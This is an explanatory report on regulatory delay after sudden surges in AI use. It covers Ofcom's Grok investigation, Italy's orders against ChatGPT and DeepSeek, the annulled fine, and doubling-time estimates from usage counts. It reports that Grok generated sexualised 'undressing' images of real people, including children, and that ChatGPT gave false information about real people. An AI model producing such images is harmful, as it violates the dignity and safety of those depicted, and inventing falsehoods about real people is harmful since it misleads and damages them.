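# How fast regulators respond to sudden surges in AI use, and what delay costs

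## What a sudden surge in AI use is and how regulatory delay is measured

Regulatory delay is the time between a product's arrival, or the harm it does, and the response of the responsible public authorities. Delay matters in artificial intelligence because some products reach millions of people within days of launch, while an investigation usually takes months and a change in the law a year or more. The measured delay in a single case can be short or long, depending on which two dates are compared.

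In late December 2025, for example, users of the social network X were asking its chatbot, xAI's Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 tweets mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53% contained people in "minimal attire", Computer Weekly reported. Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications and online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January, demanded an explanation by 9 January, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), updated on 14 October, shows that nine months later officials were still gathering evidence. They had not decided whether they had grounds even for a provisional notice, the step before a final decision.

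### New products and new features

A *diffusion shock* is a rise in use so fast that an AI product or feature reaches millions of people before any regulator has examined it. The *surge date* is the day use visibly begins to rise sharply, which can be launch day or months later.

Some surges come from a new product. The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it reportedly had a million users in five days, according to Mondaq's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*. A regulator may know very little about the company behind such a product, because there may be no local office and no earlier filings. The surge is easy to notice, though, because every user is new and the press reports the numbers.

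Other shocks come from a feature that a company switches on for people who already use its service. Nobody has to sign up, so the number of users may hardly change even when what they can do changes greatly. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly Grok users in the last quarter of 2025. That estimate covers people using the chatbot for any purpose, so it doesn't show how many were editing photographs.

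When a company adds a new feature, the regulator usually knows the company already, and the company may have a legal duty to assess the change before making it. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to update their risk assessment before any significant change to their service, and Ofcom investigated whether X had done so. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks that their services create. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual reports X had produced under that law mentioned Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's own service or a related system, and belonged in the reports either way. The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, is conducting an investigation that could settle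 the point.

### One case, several lags

Measuring regulatory delay requires a start date and an end date, and there are several options for each. The count can start at launch, at the surge or at the first reported harm. Launch is the easiest date to establish and suits a product that broke the law from its first day, but it is unfair to regulators when a product went unnoticed for months. The surge date is closer to when the risk became large, but using it requires deciding how much growth counts as a surge, and the figures mostly come from the companies. Regulators generally respond to the first reported harm, but counting from that date makes them look faster because it excludes any time when harm went unreported.

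The clock can stop at any of these points:

- **First contact**: the regulator's first formal question or request to the company. For Ofcom and X, this was 5 January 2026.
- **First binding measure**: the first order that the company must obey, or the first block on access. Often this is an *interim measure*, a temporary order that an authority makes before it has finished investigating.
- **Final decision**: the regulator's concluded finding on whether the company broke the law.
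- **Rule change**: the date on which a new law or rule written in response begins to apply. The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools came into application on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*, 342 days after the first of the tweets that AI Forensics studied. Members of the European Parliament had asked for such a ban in March, in the proposals that the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* outlines.

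Italy's first action against ChatGPT shows how much the measured delay can depend on which regulatory step is counted. On 20 March 2023, a bug exposed some users' conversations and some subscribers' payment information. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, which enforces privacy law, opened an inquiry after press reports of the bug (Garante, 2024). On 30 March, 10 days after the bug, it ordered OpenAI to temporarily limit its processing of personal data (Liguori and Foco, 2023). It adopted its final decision on 2 November 2024, more than 19 months after the bug.

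| Clock starts at | Days to the temporary order | Days to the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, 30 November 2022 | 120 | 703 |
| A million users, about 5 December 2022 | 115 | 698 |
| Data breach, 20 March 2023 | 10 | 593 |

The Garante's order came ten days after the breach of 20 March, which is remarkably fast for a public authority, and 120 days after ChatGPT's launch, which is not. According to the Garante's press release, which the publisher Otto Schmidt reposted as *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*, OpenAI gave no information to the people whose data it collected and appeared to have no legal basis for gathering personal data on a massive scale to train its models. Both faults had existed since launch, and the breach drew attention to them. Liguori and Foco also mention months of "vast media coverage" of ChatGPT before the order. The 120-day count is therefore the better measure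 of how long Italian users went without protection, while the ten-day count better measures how quickly this authority could act once something had alarmed it.

The end date also has to be chosen carefully. Associated Press (2023) described the March order as Italy "temporarily blocking" ChatGPT, but noted that it was unclear how the country would do this nationwide. Legally, the order restricted what OpenAI could do with Italians' data. It was also meant to be temporary, and in April, according to Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), the authority offered to lift it if OpenAI met a list of conditions by the end of the month. The inquiry behind the order ran for another eighteen months, so anyone who measured delay only up to the first binding order would count the matter as closed in spring 2023.

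Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, divides the delay by its cause. *Observational lag* is the time until a technology's effects become reliably visible. *Institutional lag* runs from a verified signal to a substantive response, and *distributive lag* is the time until support reaches the people affected. Liu writes about robots and their effect on work, so the scheme needs some adapting for chatbots, but its test of what counts as a response applies well to them. Opening a formal regulatory review or changing an enforceable obligation counts, but public statements and preliminary consultations do not. By that test, Ofcom's response to Grok dates from 12 January, when it opened the investigation, rather than from its first message a week earlier. Liu also cautions that an authority can respond quickly to everything it sees and still lag badly if it sees only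 a small share of what companies have deployed.

None of these end points marks the day the product itself changed. On 15 January 2026, ten days after first contact, Ofcom noted X's statement that it had put measures in place to stop the Grok account creating intimate images of people. Ofcom had issued no order by then. For a person whose photograph was circulating, this date may have mattered more than any formal step, though its reliability depends on X's statement.

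An average over finished cases alone makes regulators look faster than they are, because it leaves out many of the slowest cases. Ofcom's investigation, for example, was still open on 14 October 2026 after 275 days, so its time to a final decision is at least 275 days. Statisticians call such a figure censored.

### Which authorities act first

Data protection authorities often move first because almost every AI service handles personal data, which gives them jurisdiction without a new AI law. Italy's Garante relied on ordinary privacy law against ChatGPT. It blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on 30 January 2025 (Chiara, 2025).

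Online safety regulators, such as Ofcom and the European Commission under the Digital Services Act, supervise services on which people see one another's content, so their reach depends on the form a product takes. The Online Safety Act covers images that Grok posts on X but may not cover a chatbot that one person uses in private. Ofcom (2026) published an update on 3 February setting out the Act's limits for AI chatbots. Before that, it had been checking whether xAI, as distinct from X, had a case to answer.

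Telecoms regulators oversee the companies that carry calls and internet traffic, and in some countries they can have those companies block a service. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission polices automated phone calls, including those that use cloned voices. Britain's Ofcom regulates both telecoms and online safety, but under the Online Safety Act it needs a court order to make internet providers block a site.

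Market regulators enforce consumer, competition and product rules. The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing rules under the EU's AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Several regulators can investigate the same product at once. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*, by the law firm CMS, covers a British case in which the data protection regulator and Ofcom were both investigating Grok under different laws. Anyone measuring a single British response time would have to choose between them.

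Nearly all these authorities act after release. The alternative is *review before release*, meaning any examination by a public authority, or reported to one, that takes place before the public can use a product. Medicines regulators work this way. Nobody uses the product unexamined, but the developer has to wait, as do the people who would have benefited from the product sooner. The risk assessments that British and EU law required of X fall in between. They are supposed to come before a significant change, but the company writes them itself, and a regulator may find out what is missing only after the harm.

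### Who may act in the European Union

Within the EU, the speed of a privacy case also depends on where the company has its offices. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in *Section 2 Competence, tasks and powers*, makes each national authority competent on its own territory. When a company processes data across borders, *Article 56 Competence of the lead supervisory authority* (2016) gives the lead to the authority in the country of the company's main or only EU establishment. Other authorities keep the cases that concern only an establishment in their own country or substantially affect people only there. Lawyers call this the "one-stop shop". Inside Privacy's *CJEU decides on competence of supervisory authorities to bring cases* explains that companies like the rule because they answer to one authority instead of many. The rule was disputed before the EU's Court of Justice, which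 in June 2021 allowed authorities other than the lead to take companies to national courts, under strict conditions.

If a company has no establishment in the EU, it has no lead authority, and every national authority may act. Bird & Bird's *Guide to the GDPR* quotes the recital that extends national authorities' powers to companies outside the EU that target its residents. OpenAI had no EU establishment in March 2023, so the Garante could issue its order without waiting for a lead authority. Other national authorities opened their own investigations, and a joint taskforce had to coordinate them. On 15 February 2024 OpenAI set up an Irish establishment and Ireland's regulator became its lead authority, though the earlier national cases stayed open.

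A start-up that ignores Europe until its product takes off can face action from whichever national authority moves fastest, while a company with a Dublin office deals mainly with the Irish one. This suggests that new products should draw binding measures faster in the EU than new features at established firms. One Italian order is thin evidence for that, and national authorities vary widely in how willing they are to act first.

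### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

Scholars worried about late regulation long before chatbots, and David Collingridge set out the best-known version of the problem in 1980, in *The Social Control of Technology*. As Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) summarise the dilemma in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, intervention is possible in a technology's early stages, but its effects are uncertain, and by the time they are clear, the technology is entrenched and change is costly.

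A diffusion shock shortens the early stage, perhaps to a few days, but does not necessarily make the product hard to change. ChatGPT and Grok run on their companies' own servers, so one update reaches every user at once, and X announced its restrictions on Grok while the images were still in the news. Such services become harder to change for social and commercial reasons, as people build habits and businesses around them and companies come to depend on the revenue. Collingridge's dilemma is more severe for models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

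The *pacing problem* is the claim that law cannot change as fast as technology does. Carvão and colleagues trace the term to Gary Marchant and colleagues in 2011 and to Lyria Bennett Moses in 2007. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, attribute the problem partly to policymakers' tendency to pass a law and then leave it alone for five or ten years.

Reuel and Undheim's main example is the EU's AI Act. The Commission proposed it in April 2021 with obligations that depended on how risky each use of AI was. ChatGPT arrived nineteen months later, during negotiations, and the general-purpose models behind such products did not fit the scheme because the same model can serve both harmless and dangerous uses. Negotiators had to add provisions for them. Reuel and Undheim point out that if these models had taken off after the Act became law, it might have been largely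 ineffective against them, and they conclude that lawmakers should build regular revision into the rules. The example also suggests that if the EU had legislated faster, it would have had a finished AI law in 2022 without provisions for the products that were about to reach the most people.

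## How fast new AI products spread: evidence from usage counts

Usage counts for AI products come from the companies, from firms that estimate app downloads and web traffic, and from population surveys, and they often use different units. A sign-up is a new account, which its owner may never use again. A download puts an app on a phone, whether or not anyone opens it. Active users are the people who used a product at least once in a day, a week or a month, and the monthly number is the largest because it includes people who came only once. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) reported that ChatGPT had about 13 million visitors a day in January 2023 and an estimated 100 million users over the month, nearly eight times the daily figure.

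### Company statements

Only a company can count its own users directly, but it also decides which numbers to publish and when. Korzekwa (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, traced the claim that ChatGPT gained a million users in its first week to a single tweet by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Korzekwa saw no strong reason to doubt the claim, but noted that it was imprecise and came from someone with a product to promote.

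Some OpenAI staff bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account that Willison (2023) quotes. If a regulator had asked the company for a forecast in November 2022, the answer might well have been ten times too low.

Executives' remarks can also be very imprecise. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 Altman suggested that ChatGPT's user base had doubled in a few weeks and that one in ten people used OpenAI's systems. One in ten people would be about 800 million, but EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s path to 1 billion users* (2025) put the most consistent figure for weekly users at 500 million. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimated that by July, three months after Altman's remark, around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT, which is fewer people than 10% of the whole population.

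OpenAI released its video app Sora on 30 September 2025, for iPhones in the United States and Canada only. The head of Sora, Bill Peebles, said it passed a million downloads in under five days, according to BGR's *Sora Reaches 1M Downloads On iPhone Faster Than ChatGPT* (2025). The number of people who could make videos with it must have been smaller, because they also needed an invitation. The comparison in the title is with ChatGPT's iPhone app, not with the website that OpenAI launched in November 2022. Users posted invitation codes on X, and the limits on who could join did not keep demand small. Sora is therefore a caution about *staged release*, which means opening a product to a limited group first and widening access in steps.

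Meta's Muse, an AI agent, had more than 10 million accounts after a month and a half, CNA reported in October 2026. The number of accounts doesn't show how many people kept using the agent, and a single total gives no growth rate.

### Estimates from app stores and web traffic

Several firms sell estimates of how many people use an app or website, which they make by observing a sample of users and scaling up. Sensor Tower says it tracks 5 million consumers worldwide, according to Muppidi in *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up*, and Similarweb draws partly on data from browser extensions. These estimates cover rival products by the same method, and a regulator can get them without asking the company behind the product. They may be less accurate during a sudden surge, because the people who rush to a new product may not resemble the sample.

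Outside estimates can be too low or too high. App trackers estimated 627,000 Sora downloads in the first seven days, at least a third below the company's figure for the first five days. For ChatGPT in early 2023, the outside estimate was the higher one. The investment bank UBS used Similarweb data to estimate 100 million monthly users, while the New York Times, citing two people with knowledge of the figures, reported more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day two months after launch. Willison (2023), quoting the newspaper, judged its number much more reliable, but Korzekwa provisionally accepted the 100 million. The true number of users in January 2023 may therefore be as little as a third of the widely cited figure.

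Another widely repeated milestone, 10 million ChatGPT users on day 40 (9 January 2023), comes from *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (2025) by the American venture capital firm a16z. ITIF (2023), an American think tank, reported UBS's estimate that ChatGPT already had 57 million users by the end of December, so the two figures must measure different things. The 10 million is plausibly a count of daily users, since it is just below the January average of 13 million visitors a day.

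The early figures for DeepSeek are just as unclear. a16z says the company reported a million users in 14 days and 10 million in 20. *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT* (Ariel, 2025), published on 24 January 2025, gave an estimate by the app-tracking firm Appfigures that the app, launched two weeks earlier, had passed a million downloads from Apple's and Google's stores. The 14-day figure probably comes from this estimate, in which case it counts downloads, not users.

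a16z also dates the launch of DeepSeek's app to 25 January, by which time people had already downloaded it a million times. The Chinese data firm QuestMobile gives 11 January, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese DeepSeek surpasses 110 million cumulative downloads within one month of launch*. Day 20 is then 31 January, and TrendForce's *China’s DeepSeek Hits 20M Daily Active Users, Reaching 40% of ChatGPT’s Base* (2025) has the app above 20 million daily users by that point. Sensor Tower counted 16 million downloads in the first 18 days, as Bloomberg's *DeepSeek app holds top global spot in downloads, led by India* (2025) reported. The 10 million milestone is, if anything, too low.

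QuestMobile's totals are much larger, at 110 million downloads by 9 February and a peak of 97 million weekly users. KrASIA's *DeepSeek hit 33.7 million users in January* gives a monthly figure of about a third of that peak. Some of the gap is because much of the growth came in the last days of January and in February. More of it is probably because some Western trackers leave out Chinese app stores.

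QuestMobile's weekly series also shows that the launch date can be the wrong date to count from, because the surge in downloads of DeepSeek's app came about two weeks after its launch. Users downloaded the app about 285,000 times in the week from 13 January, 2.26 million times in the following week, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and 63 million times in the week from 27 January.

A national regulator's authority mostly concerns people in its own country, so worldwide totals are of limited use to it. The Korean firm WiseApp estimated that DeepSeek had 1.21 million users in South Korea in the fourth week of January, Bloomingbit reported. That already made DeepSeek the country's second most used generative AI app.

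The largest recent estimate is for ChatGPT's mobile app, which reached 1 billion monthly users in May 2026 by Sensor Tower's calculation, according to Gulf News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time* (2026). The article says this took roughly three years from the app's release. TechSpot (2026) counts from the chatbot's launch in November 2022 and gets three and a half years. Google Maps, the previous record holder, took about five. OpenAI's own count of active users was 1 billion only around September 2026 and reached 1.2 billion two months later, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). OpenAI usually publishes weekly figures, which may be why its count reached 1 billion later than Sensor Tower's.

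### Population surveys

Surveys of AI use can cover people who use it through a website, an app or a workplace account, as well as people who never use it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, updated in November 2026, compares several of these surveys. Self-reported use of generative AI in the United States reached 62% in May 2026. Nearly 90% of users said they used it every week, and a quarter said they used it every day, which implies that roughly 15% of American adults use generative AI daily.

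Surveys may undercount AI use because respondents may not recognise tools built into other software as AI. Survey results also conflict. One recent survey found a decline in the use of generative AI at work, while two others found continued increases towards 50%.

Surveys are of little help during a surge because they take place months apart and most ask about generative AI in general. A product could gain and lose tens of millions of users between two rounds without the change appearing in the results. Surveys are more useful for measuring how much use remains after the first rush.

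### Doubling times

The *doubling time*, the number of days in which the number of users doubles, allows a comparison of products of different sizes. If a count rises from N₁ to N₂ in t days, and growth is steady, the doubling time is

t × ln 2 ÷ ln(N₂ ÷ N₁).

DeepSeek grew from 1 million to 10 million users in six days, from day 14 to day 20. ChatGPT took 35 days, from day 5 to day 40. A tenfold rise is about 3.32 doublings, so DeepSeek's user count doubled about every 1.8 days and ChatGPT's about every 10.5 days. At those rates, in the week a regulator might spend drafting its first letter, ChatGPT would grow by about 60% and DeepSeek nearly fifteenfold.

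Because the milestones mix downloads with users, the table sets them beside other series. For QuestMobile's downloads it adds up the weekly figures.

| Product and period | What the count shows | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, day 14 to day 20 | 1 million to 10 million users (a16z) | 1.8 days |
| DeepSeek, 25 to 28 January 2025 | 8.2 million to 49 million website visits a day (Similarweb) | 1.2 days |
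| DeepSeek, 26 January to 2 February 2025 | about 2.5 million to 65.5 million total downloads (QuestMobile) | 1.5 days |
| DeepSeek, 2 to 9 February 2025 | 65.5 million to 110 million total downloads (QuestMobile) | 9.4 days |
| ChatGPT, day 5 to day 40 | 1 million to 10 million users (a16z) | 10.5 days |
| ChatGPT, day 5 to about day 61 | 1 million to 100 million users (UBS) | 8.4 days |
| ChatGPT, day 5 to about day 61 | 1 million to 30 million users (New York Times) | 11.4 days |
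| ChatGPT, November 2023 to August 2024 | 100 million to 200 million weekly users (a16z) | 9 months |
| ChatGPT, about September to November 2026 | 1 billion to 1.2 billion active users (OpenAI) | 7.6 months |

The doubling times vary less than the user counts they are calculated from. The two estimates of ChatGPT's users after two months differ by a factor of more than three, but the resulting doubling times range only from 8.4 to 11.4 days. All three data series for DeepSeek in late January give doubling times between one and two days.

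Early growth rates hold only for the period they measure. Similarweb figures in TechRadar's *Exponential growth but for how long* (2025) show DeepSeek's daily visits peaking at 49 million on 28 January and falling 40% to 29.2 million three days later. Gordon (2023) reported in *Has the ChatGPT bubble burst?* that ChatGPT's traffic fell for the first time in June 2023, and a16z found its monthly visits nearly flat from March 2023 to April 2024. Anyone who had extended ChatGPT's growth curve from its first two months would have badly overestimated its growth over the following year.

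Some non-AI products have spread this fast too. In Korzekwa's comparison, the mobile game Pokémon GO went from 10 million downloads on day 7 to 100 million on day 27 in 2016, doubling about every six days. That is faster than ChatGPT, though not faster than DeepSeek at its peak, and it undermines the claim that ChatGPT set an outright record. But Korzekwa found months of press coverage before the game's release, which could have warned regulators, and no news articles about ChatGPT before its launch.

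### Features inside an existing service

OpenAI added an image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said that over 130 million people used it in the first week and made over 700 million images, or about five each, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week*. ChatGPT had passed 400 million weekly users in February, so the number of people who tried the feature in its first week was about a third of that audience.

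A doubling time describes the growth of a product that gains users gradually. People hear of it, find the app, create an account and tell others, and the number of people who can spread the word limits each day's growth. But when a company switches on a feature inside an existing service, the number of people who can use it goes from zero to the size of the service, or of whichever group the company admits first. A doubling time can't be calculated for that jump because the starting number is zero.

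The pace then depends on how many existing users take an interest and on whether the company's servers can cope. Altman warned after the image launch that limited capacity could delay other products and disrupt the service. Morris (2025) reported that the feature also attracted new users, with ChatGPT gaining a million sign-ups in one hour, whereas its first million users took five days. Executives gave all these figures while the launch was getting good publicity. Even if the figures are too high by half, the feature reached as large an audience in a week as ChatGPT did in its first month or more.

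Use of a feature like this surges almost as soon as it launches. Regulators may not get a warning from download rankings either, because many of the users already have the app.

### Fast access and slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that AI will transform society slowly, with the largest economic and social effects unfolding "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*). *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between the invention of a method, the making of products from it, early adoption by individuals, and adaptation, which includes the changes in organisations and law that a technology needs before it alters how work gets done. Counts of users and downloads measure early adoption but provide almost no evidence about adaptation.

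The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that people are slow to change their habits and gives an example from ChatGPT. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its slower "thinking" models, hardly anyone was using them. Use then rose dramatically in 2025, when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. The example also shows how quickly a company can change what people use by altering a default, which is how features spread suddenly.

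The survey evidence mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Only a quarter of American users of generative AI use it every day. Senior executives in seven countries, surveyed between May and July 2026, expected only modest growth in the share of firms using AI over the next three years. However, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often, and for a wider range of tasks, the longer they have had it. This is company data, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that most users are merely curious. Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%, so use has deepened faster in private life than in the workplace. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account fairly well, because individuals can change their habits without waiting for an employer or a legislature.

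For regulators, the disagreement matters less than it seems, because different harms depend on different kinds of use. Large job losses, or a hospital system that can't function without one supplier's model, require deep adoption, in which organisations rebuild their work around the technology. That takes years, which leaves time to legislate.

Other harms can result from a single use. Someone can make a fake nude image of a classmate or commit fraud with a cloned voice on the first day and never open the tool again. The victim does not have to use the product, so neither the number of users nor how often they return measures how many people are at risk. Users can also lose privacy with their first message, for example by pasting medical records into a chatbot. A survey finding that most users are occasional would therefore not show that these risks are low.

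Some harms lie between the two. Emotional dependence on a chatbot, or delusions that a flattering one reinforces, usually require repeated use by one person but no change by any organisation. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI companions and what some call "AI psychosis" took most observers by surprise, whereas widely predicted harms such as AI manipulation of elections had not materialised. They conclude that policymakers must be able to react quickly to effects that nobody can foresee, even if transformation takes decades. The useful figures for these harms are the number of heavy users and the hours they spend, which headline counts of downloads, sign-ups and monthly users do not include.

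## Case histories of chatbots: ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's Garante restricted ChatGPT in March 2023 and DeepSeek in January 2025, using the same power under the same law. OpenAI changed its product, and ChatGPT was back in Italy within a month. DeepSeek replied that European law did not apply to it, and the Italian ban was still in force more than a year later. In South Korea, DeepSeek answered the regulator's questions, made fixes and reopened after ten weeks.

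### ChatGPT in Italy

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview and began selling subscriptions on 1 February 2023. By March the service had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which the authority fined OpenAI. The company argued that it had never planned a major consumer service and that the GDPR began to apply only once people in the EU had discovered ChatGPT and started using it. Its lawyers started documenting a legal basis for training on users' conversations on 11 January, six weeks after launch, and finished a first draft on 24 February.

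The Garante rejected this argument, which any company surprised by its own success could make. It held that a company must comply before it processes personal data and cannot choose a later date based on how popular the product becomes. It also gave no weight to OpenAI's argument that it was a small research organisation with limited resources.

The case began with a bug on 20 March 2023 that affected up to 440 people in Italy. OpenAI reported the bug three days later to the Irish authority, because the company was about to open a subsidiary in Dublin. It assumed that the Irish would pass the report on, but the Garante learned of the bug from the press.

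On 30 March the Garante's president used an internal rule for urgent cases to issue an emergency order under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which lets an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. The Garante announced the order on 31 March, 121 days after ChatGPT's launch. Besides the lack of information and of a legal basis for training, it objected that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people and did not check users' ages, although the service was meant for people over 13.

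OpenAI responded by closing access from Italy. The Garante first contacted the company on 4 April, when it sent formal questions five days after the order. A regulator can issue a binding order before making contact when the main faults are visible from outside, as a missing privacy notice is.

On 11 April the Garante suspended the order subject to nine conditions, this time using Article 58(2)(d), which lets it make a company bring its processing into line with the law. The first seven were due by 30 April. The table groups all nine by subject.

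| What the Garante required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| A notice explaining how it uses personal data for training, with a link that people see before they sign up | Published the notice and put links on the home, log-in and registration pages |
| A way for users and non-users to object to training on their data | Provided online forms and an email address |
| A way to correct false statements about a person, or erase the data if correction was impossible | Offered removal on request and said it was still researching correction |
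| Consent or legitimate interest, in place of a contract, as the legal basis for training | Chose legitimate interest, which requires no consent but lets people object |
| An age gate when the service reopened | Asked for a date of birth, refused under-13s, and had older children confirm that a parent agreed |
| A plan for real age checks by 31 May, in operation by 30 September | Sent options on 31 May and named an outside contractor, Yoti, on 29 September |
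| A publicity campaign in the main Italian media by 15 May, agreed with the Garante | Placed an interview and advertisements in newspapers without agreeing them first |

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day, 29 days after the order. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* gives the same date. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI also promised to make its privacy policy more visible.

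OpenAI made the required changes to text, forms and sign-up screens in 17 days. The harder problems took longer or remained unsolved. A child could pass the April age gate by typing a false date of birth, and OpenAI did not name the contractor that would verify ages until six months after the order. It never found a reliable way to correct what the model said about a particular person.

The ban probably brought forward some changes that OpenAI was already preparing and added others, such as the age gate, that it was not preparing. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that OpenAI would have made none of the changes voluntarily. That is probably too strong, because the company had drafted its legal assessment in February and amended its privacy policy on 14 March, before both the bug and the order. But the March policy was in English only, did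 not disclose to non-users that OpenAI was training on their data, and did not make clear to users that it was training on theirs.

### The fine and its annulment

The inquiry continued after ChatGPT reopened. The Garante sent more questions in October 2023, gave OpenAI formal notice of the alleged violations on 26 January 2024, and heard the company's defence in April. It fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.58% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2023, in a final decision adopted on 2 November and published on 20 December. OpenAI also had to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

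The largest part of the fine, €9 million, was for the missing legal basis, the poor information and the lack of age checks. Another €5.68 million, more than a third of the total, was for the mishandled publicity campaign of May 2023, which OpenAI ran after the emergency order while it was trying to comply. A further €320,000 was for failing to report the breach to the right authority.

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, annulled the whole decision. The judge ruled only on the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, that the Garante was no longer the competent authority, and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law.

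The ruling depends on when OpenAI gained an EU establishment. OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the emergency order, but the Irish authority recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment only on 15 February 2024. From then on, the GDPR's one-stop shop gave Ireland the lead on cross-border cases. Under a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, the body of national authorities, if a company gains an EU establishment while a case is open, the case moves to the country of establishment unless the first authority has already made its final decision. The opinion isn't binding law, but the court treated it as an authoritative guide.

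The Garante had expected this objection. It had kept the violations it considered finished before February 2024 and sent Ireland those it considered continuing, including the inaccuracy of ChatGPT's statements about people. The court rejected this division. The 2019 opinion describes its subject as "mainly" continuing violations, and the judge reasoned that "mainly" does not exclude finished ones. Dividing cases this way would also force a court to decide what kind of violation had occurred before it knew which authority had jurisdiction.

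The Garante therefore lost its case because of the delay. To keep it, the authority needed to reach a final decision within 322 days of the emergency order, but it took 583. It had opened the formal sanctions procedure only 20 days before Ireland became the lead authority.

Lawyers disagree about what happens to the allegations now. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the case to pass to the Irish authority with the substance of the allegations intact. *Establish, Then Escape*, a legal commentary, doubts that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If it can't, no authority can, and a company under investigation could escape a fine by opening an EU office before the final decision. The court assumed that Ireland could take over, since it held that the Garante should have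 transferred the proceedings there, but it did not explain how Ireland would acquire power over earlier conduct. The judgment is also a weak precedent, because a single judge decided it at first instance and split the legal costs on the ground that the questions were new.

The day after the ruling, the Garante had not decided whether to appeal. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, no other European authority had by then published a final decision on the launch of ChatGPT, although several had opened investigations in 2023. The annulment did not affect the emergency order or the changes that followed it. The quick temporary measure therefore had a lasting effect on the product, even though the slower final decision has so far had no legal effect.

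### DeepSeek in Italy and Greece

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, as the Italian news service QuotidianoPiù (2025) reported nine days later. *DeepSeek One Year Later*, a legal study of how regulators responded, dates the release to 27 January. That was the day of the market shock, when the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $589 billion in value.

Altroconsumo, a leading Italian consumer organisation, complained to the Garante at the end of January. A legal report by Euroconsumers (2025), the group to which Altroconsumo belongs, had already addressed jurisdiction. DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU, so there was no lead authority, and the Garante could assess the service itself under Article 55 of the GDPR.

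On 28 January the Garante wrote to the two DeepSeek companies, in Hangzhou and Beijing. It asked what personal data they collected, from where, for what purpose and on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. It also asked what they had used to train the model and how they informed people whose data they had taken from the web. The companies had 20 days to answer, as Fortune's *Italy briefly blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns* (2025) reported.

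The companies replied within two days. They said that they did not operate in Italy and had no plans to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. *DeepSeek One Year Later* dates the reply to 29 January, while the Garante's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), a press release of 30 January, says it arrived that day. The authority called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory". Its staff had found that the app was gone from the stores but the website still worked in Italy for people who had already registered.

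The Garante issued its order on 30 January, effective as soon as the companies received it, and opened an investigation at the same time. The legal basis was again Article 58(2)(f), but the *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) imposed a "definitive" limitation, whereas the ChatGPT order had been provisional. The word is misleading, because the inquiry was still under way. D'Ottavio, in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, explains that the limitation lasts until the company has clarified and fixed the problems.

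The Garante found several breaches on the first day. DeepSeek had no representative in the EU, which Article 27 requires of companies that serve people there without an establishment. Its privacy policy was in English only and did not link each use of data to a legal basis. According to the policy, DeepSeek stored users' data in China, which the Garante held breached the security rules of Article 32. The privacy blog datenschutz notizen reports that the Garante also found that DeepSeek had breached its duty to cooperate by not explaining its data processing.

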